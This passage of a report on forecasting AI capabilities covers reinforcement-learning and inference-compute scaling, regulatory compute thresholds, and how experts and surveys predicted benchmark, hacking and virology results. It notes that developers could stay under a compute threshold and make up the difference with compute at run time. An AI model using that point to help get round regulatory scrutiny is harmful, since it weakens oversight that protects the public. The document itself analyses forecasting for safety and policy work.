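A pretraining forecast is still useful if the forecaster adds a second step for reinforcement learning. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, likewise reports that lower pretraining loss led to better results after reinforcement learning. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that a short post-training stage does not easily teach basic skills that pretraining left out. In its 8-billion-parameter models, even the simplest two-step reasoning began to appear only after a trillion tokens. A developer with a weak base model therefore has some reason to expect a weak finished model, though nobody has shown that the chess formula holds at frontier scale.

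The forecasts are least certain on tasks unlike the training problems, which is where a safety tester needs them. Khatri and colleagues measured success on held-out problems from the same collection they trained on. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 maths problems. On many tasks outside maths, one model improved while the other got worse. The researchers tried forecasting with both the S-curve and the straight line, and the accuracy of the forecasts depended on the mix of training problems and on the test.

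Two other papers from October 2026 are more encouraging. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports accurate forecasts for runs with up to 100 times more compute, but for agents in two video games rather than language models. In *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026), Szot, Abnar and colleagues trained 849 language models at Apple on artificial tasks that require software tools, and derived a formula that predicts how well such agents handle new tasks. As the amount of training data grows, a wider variety of tools and databases helps more than additional tasks. Evaluators should probably ask what a planned model will be trained on, as well as for how long.

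### Computation at the time of use

A trained model's score depends on how much computation it uses to answer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates from OpenAI's launch chart for o1 that using 100 times more computation per problem raised the model's score on the AIME maths competition from about 20% to about 80%. If the rise was even, each tenfold increase added about 30 points. A forecast of 50% would then be right after the first tenfold increase, but about 30 points off at either end of the range.

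The same chart shows that 100 times more reinforcement learning raised the score from about 33% to about 66%, roughly half the slope for compute at the time of use. Ord concludes in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that reinforcement learning typically needs 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more compute at the time of use. Epoch thinks this conclusion is based on little data. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, and better training methods can steepen the slope. Khatri and colleagues' training recipe had more than twice the slope of an older one, though at a much smaller scale than o1.

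The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on how many attempts the model gets. After reinforcement learning, Cheng and colleagues most often saw the chance of success on a single attempt rise while the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts fell. On a puzzle called BoxNet, which the Qwen base model rarely solved, both rose, from 3.8% to 9.9% for one attempt and from 34% to 51% for 1,024. A forecast for one attempt may therefore not predict the chances of an attacker who can try many times.

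Agent software adds further uncertainty because people keep improving it. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) describes how such software raised the accuracy of GPT-5.4-mini without changing its weights. The gain was larger when a stronger model wrote the software than when GPT-5.4-mini wrote its own. A model's capabilities a year after release may therefore depend partly on models that don't exist when its developer tests it.

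Models can learn to do some of the work of agent software themselves, as happened on SWE-bench Verified, where the advantage of elaborate agent software nearly disappeared. But *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) reports that models trained to imitate a system with agent software performed worse than that system when they were the same size as the model it used. Larger models and longer reasoning narrowed or closed the gap.

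*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, recommends that testers ask what someone with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, instead of searching for the model's absolute limit. Those resources can include things no tester has, such as a government's secret list of software flaws.

A usable forecast might then be that the planned model will break into 20% to 40% of the test networks, given a command shell and internet access, $2,000 of computation per attempt, 50 attempts per target and a month of work on the agent software. The forecast also needs a date, because the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls over time. Epoch estimates that it falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year, partly because newer and smaller models catch up. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 at first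 would cost $5,000 a year later, so a tester with a budget of $5,000 would miss an ability that many more people could afford the following year.

### What this does to compute thresholds

Laws that use training compute to decide which models need scrutiny rely on compute being a fair guide to ability. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and uses another 20% of that amount for reasoning training. The total is 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the European threshold of 10²⁵. If the reasoning training gives a compute-equivalent gain of 10, the model would do as well on some science and maths tests as a model pretrained with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, eight times the threshold, and given no reasoning training. Yet the law would treat it the same as a model that received only the 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining.

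Models trained with more compute are not always more capable. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than the earlier and weaker GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. A count of all training compute would include reinforcement learning, which made up more than half of the total for Composer 1.5, but it would leave out the compute used to run a model after training. *The Inference Gap* warns that developers could keep a training run below a threshold and make up the difference by using more compute when the model runs.

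Goemans and colleagues give the example of a technique that generates many answers and repeatedly combines them. With it, an open model with only 4 billion parameters performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini.

Compute thresholds are still useful because a developer knows its compute budget before there is a model to test, and a very large pretraining run provides a stronger base for everything added later. Regulators can reasonably use compute to decide who must report and run tests, provided they don't treat a model below the threshold as safe. If MIRI's estimate is even roughly right, an ability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today will take less than 2 × 10²³ in a year, so a fixed threshold would soon miss models as capable as those it was meant to cover.

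Open weights make the problem harder because the company that adds a capability may not be the one that pretrained the model. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says that Composer 2 and the much better Composer 2.5 were both built from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the AI newsletter *The Batch*, describes Composer 2.5 as rivalling GPT-5.5 at coding. Moonshot could have forecast and tested Kimi K2.5 perfectly without knowing what Cursor would build from it.

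## Forecasts by experts and forecasting contests

Formulas fitted to compute and past scores leave out much of what people know. Someone who follows a company closely may have heard that its next model will be trained on hacking tasks, and a virologist may doubt that a model with a high exam score would be much help in a laboratory. Researchers therefore also ask experts and experienced forecasters for their judgement. Since 2021, they have mostly underestimated progress on benchmarks, but they have both overestimated and underestimated what AI would do outside benchmarks.

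### Scoring a forecast

A forecasting question needs a date and a rule for settling the answer so that forecasts can be scored. Forecasters give a probability for a yes-or-no question. For a quantity, such as a benchmark score, they usually give a median and a range. A good forecaster's 80% ranges contain the true value about 80% of the time.

The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* supplies an example from a tournament held in 2022. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on mostly political questions, put the chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 at 2.3%. AI experts put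 it at 8.6%. AI systems did reach that level in July 2025, so the scores are

superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.955

AI experts: (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.835.

If no AI had succeeded, both scores would have been below 0.01. One bad score is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since someone who gives a 2.3% chance to each of 43 unrelated events should expect about one of them to happen. But the same forecasters made similar mistakes on other AI questions.

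### Two early contests

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid forecasters on a platform called Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks at the end of each June from 2022 to 2025. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition problems, and the best model at the time solved 6.9% of it. The forecasters expected the best score to be 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025.

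Google's Minerva model scored 50.3% on the day of the first deadline, so models had almost reached the 2025 forecast three years early. If Google had published a day later, that year's forecast would have been much more accurate. On MMLU, the best score was 67.5%, against a forecast of 57.1%. Both results were outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. Their forecast for a video test was about 2 points too low. They overestimated progress only on a test of whether image-recognition systems can withstand deliberate attacks, where they expected 70.4% and the best system scored 66.6%.

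Steinhardt then began forecasting too. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) scores the new forecasts and shows that Steinhardt did fairly well. The June 2023 result on MATH, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, and the MMLU result fell at the 66th. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters got MATH about right but were again far too low on MMLU. At one point their median MMLU forecast was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had estimated that combining two existing methods would give 74.2%.

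Steinhardt had also published the reasoning behind the forecast, which is rarer and probably more useful than the number itself. It listed the likely sources of improvement, most of which occurred. Its main omission was that larger models are usually trained on more text as well.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions on AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons and climate. The outcomes of 38 questions are now known. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome on four of the AI questions.

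| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Some of the experts' lead over superforecasters may have come from hearing about new results sooner. In the first round, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance of a MATH score above 55% by 2024. Minerva scored 50% at about the time they answered, and they raised their forecasts in the later round. Across all subjects, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate.

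The tournament also compared forecasters with two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The median of everyone's forecasts was much better than a typical individual's, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The simple rules were hard to beat because many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. The no-change rule would have been useless for MATH, where scores rose quickly.

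### A survey for each year

At the start of 2025, the newsletter AI Digest asked its readers and followers to forecast the year's AI progress, and 421 people answered. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, so they were not a neutral sample. The table compares their median forecasts, as reported in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, with the trend forecasts that Pimpale and colleagues made in February 2025. The trend forecasts are for strong agents, except on RE-Bench, where they are for the best agents Pimpale and colleagues considered.

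| Benchmark | Survey, end of 2025 | Trend, January 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 88% | 85–87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | – | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 40% | – | 40.7% |

People's forecasts were far more accurate than the trend on RE-Bench and slightly less accurate on the other two. The comparison is rough, because the agents differed and the RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven tasks. Still, the more optimistic respondents thought that tasks with quick feedback would suit the new reasoning models, a consideration that a line through past scores can't include.

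Forecasts were furthest off on Cybench, the benchmark closest to a dangerous capability. Many respondents had assumed that companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny, so they were partly forecasting what companies would publish rather than what models could do.

The forecasts also changed with the news. The median forecast for FrontierMath was about 30% too low before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, and about 10% too high afterwards. Across seven questions, respondents' 80% ranges contained the true value 77% of the time on average, close to the intended 80%. For the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, only 58% of the ranges did. The median forecast was $16 billion a year, and actual revenue was $30.4 billion. Extrapolation would also have been too low, since many respondents had assumed that revenue would keep growing two- or threefold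 a year, and it grew almost fivefold.

The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced the next survey, which again covers benchmarks, revenue and public opinion. The questions run to 31 December 2026, so nobody can fully score the survey yet.

### Expert panels since 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a panel called LEAP, which regularly collects forecasts from several hundred experts and superforecasters. Its members are a more varied group than AI Digest's readers, and so far they have been more cautious and less accurate about benchmarks.

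In August 2025, Todd, a member of the panel, expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists' forecasts (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). AI Digest's readers had already forecast 40% for the end of 2025. Models scored 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the 80% time horizon for the end of the year, meaning the longest task that a model would complete 80% of the time. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. It would reach 3.4 hours by 31 December if it doubled every seven months from then, as in METR's older trend, and 6.4 hours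 if it doubled every four months. The panel's forecasts therefore nearly matched the slower trend, though the panelists may not have calculated them from it. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

Forecasters can also over-correct. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60% range from 15 to 40. A month later, after Claude Opus 4.6 came out, Cotra wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that this forecast already looked much too conservative, and guessed over 100 hours. METR's November figure for the best public models was up to 27 hours. So far the original forecast looks better than the revised one, though the tasks have changed since January and the year has a few weeks left.

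The panel's most striking miss was in mathematics. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions with a million-dollar reward for each, and mathematicians had solved only one in 25 years. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve one by 2027, and 20% by 2030. Sceptics argued that such problems need new concepts, while models mostly recombine known techniques. In September 2026, a year after the survey, AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, although Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. AI researchers were even further off in a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, with a median date of about 2054 for solving a problem of this kind.

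Some of the panel's low forecasts, though, reflected the prize rules rather than expectations about AI. The rules require at least two years between publication and an award, and several panellists said this made the early dates almost impossible whatever happened in mathematics. If the question depends on a formal award, they may still get a good score for 2027, but their forecast would not have helped anyone who wanted to know what AI could do.

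AI systems can now make such forecasts themselves. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters in a Metaculus contest in summer 2026, but by a margin that could easily be due to chance. A year earlier, the professionals had won clearly. AI forecasters can therefore be asked hundreds of detailed questions about a planned model at little cost. But these contests cover general events, so they don't show that an AI forecaster would have avoided the mistakes people made in forecasting AI.

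### Forecasting dangerous biology

The most worrying underestimate concerns viruses. For the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

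That test asks what has gone wrong in a laboratory procedure and how to fix it. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own fields, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. Most participants in the study expected AI to match the top team only after 2030, but o3 already did when the researchers tested it in April 2025. A government that had planned its safeguards around the experts' date would have been about five years late.

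A second study found the opposite error. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, with or without help from AI models. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to forecast what share of the novices would finish all three core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
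|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The groups were roughly equal in size, and about five people succeeded in one and four in the other, so the trial can't rule out that AI helped a little. It does rule out anything like the median forecast, which would have meant about 21 successes in the AI group. The virologists, who know the work best, made the least accurate forecasts. They may have forgotten how hard it is for a beginner to keep cells alive, though Parry and colleagues caution that the groups were small.

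The two studies are consistent if models can diagnose a failed experiment on paper long before they can help a beginner do the lab work. They also suggest that people don't follow their own conditional forecasts closely. The first group's median estimate of the epidemic risk was 0.3%, or 1.5% if models met the condition. Models had met it by the time of the second study, yet the second group's median was again 0.3%. The participants and the exact definition of an epidemic differed, but it is hard to see how the first group's 1.5% can guide policy if a similar group ignores it once the condition is met. After learning the trial's results, the second group lowered its median to 0.2%.

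AI Digest asked survey respondents whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings during 2025. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a rise from low to medium for cybersecurity and 65% for model autonomy, and both happened. The median was only 30% for a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, which also happened. Many respondents had doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help. The laboratory trial gives that doubt some support, at least for the models of mid-2025. Forecasts of these ratings are only indirectly forecasts of danger, because a rating partly reflects how careful the company decides to be.

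### Which way the errors lean

Forecasts of benchmark scores clearly tend to be too low. Todd, whose forecasts also tended to be too low, gives two reasons. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace of 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also did not fully appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% can be as much progress as a later rise from 10% to 20%.

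Surveys about the distant future have shifted in the same direction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 about when machines would outperform humans at every task. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey one year before, and such a large shift in a year makes the date of little use for planning.

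The pattern does not hold outside the benchmarks. Revenue grew faster than almost anyone expected. But AI Digest's respondents predicted that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and the figure was about 0.6%. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a superforecaster compares AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges, because capabilities can grow faster than companies can deploy them. A robotaxi company, for instance, still has to win approval city by city.

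How accurate forecasts appear also depends on who picks the questions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects the most prominent public predictions about AI. Of the five resolved by September, only one had come true. The failures include claims that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code by 2025, and be smarter than any human by the end of that year. Someone who read only this list would conclude that people overestimate AI. The one correct prediction was the olympiad gold medal, which superforecasters had thought almost impossible.

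Benchmark contests have the opposite bias, toward underestimates. Organisers prefer tests on which models still do badly, because the answer isn't obvious yet, and developers then work hard on the same tests. A score of 7% can rise by 40 points but fall by at most 7, so any very large error has to be an underestimate. Questions can also become impossible to score. AI Digest's survey asked about OpenAI's risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025.

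Even when a question is well chosen, people can misreport the answer. LEAP's organisers asked experts what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average answer was 23%, which the report presented as the probability of that scenario. The organisers corrected the wording after a reader objected in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*. A safety team that commissions its own forecasts should publish the exact questions along with the answers, and choose those questions before anyone knows which tests will be interesting. For biology, it should ask both what the model will score and how many novices will finish the laboratory work.
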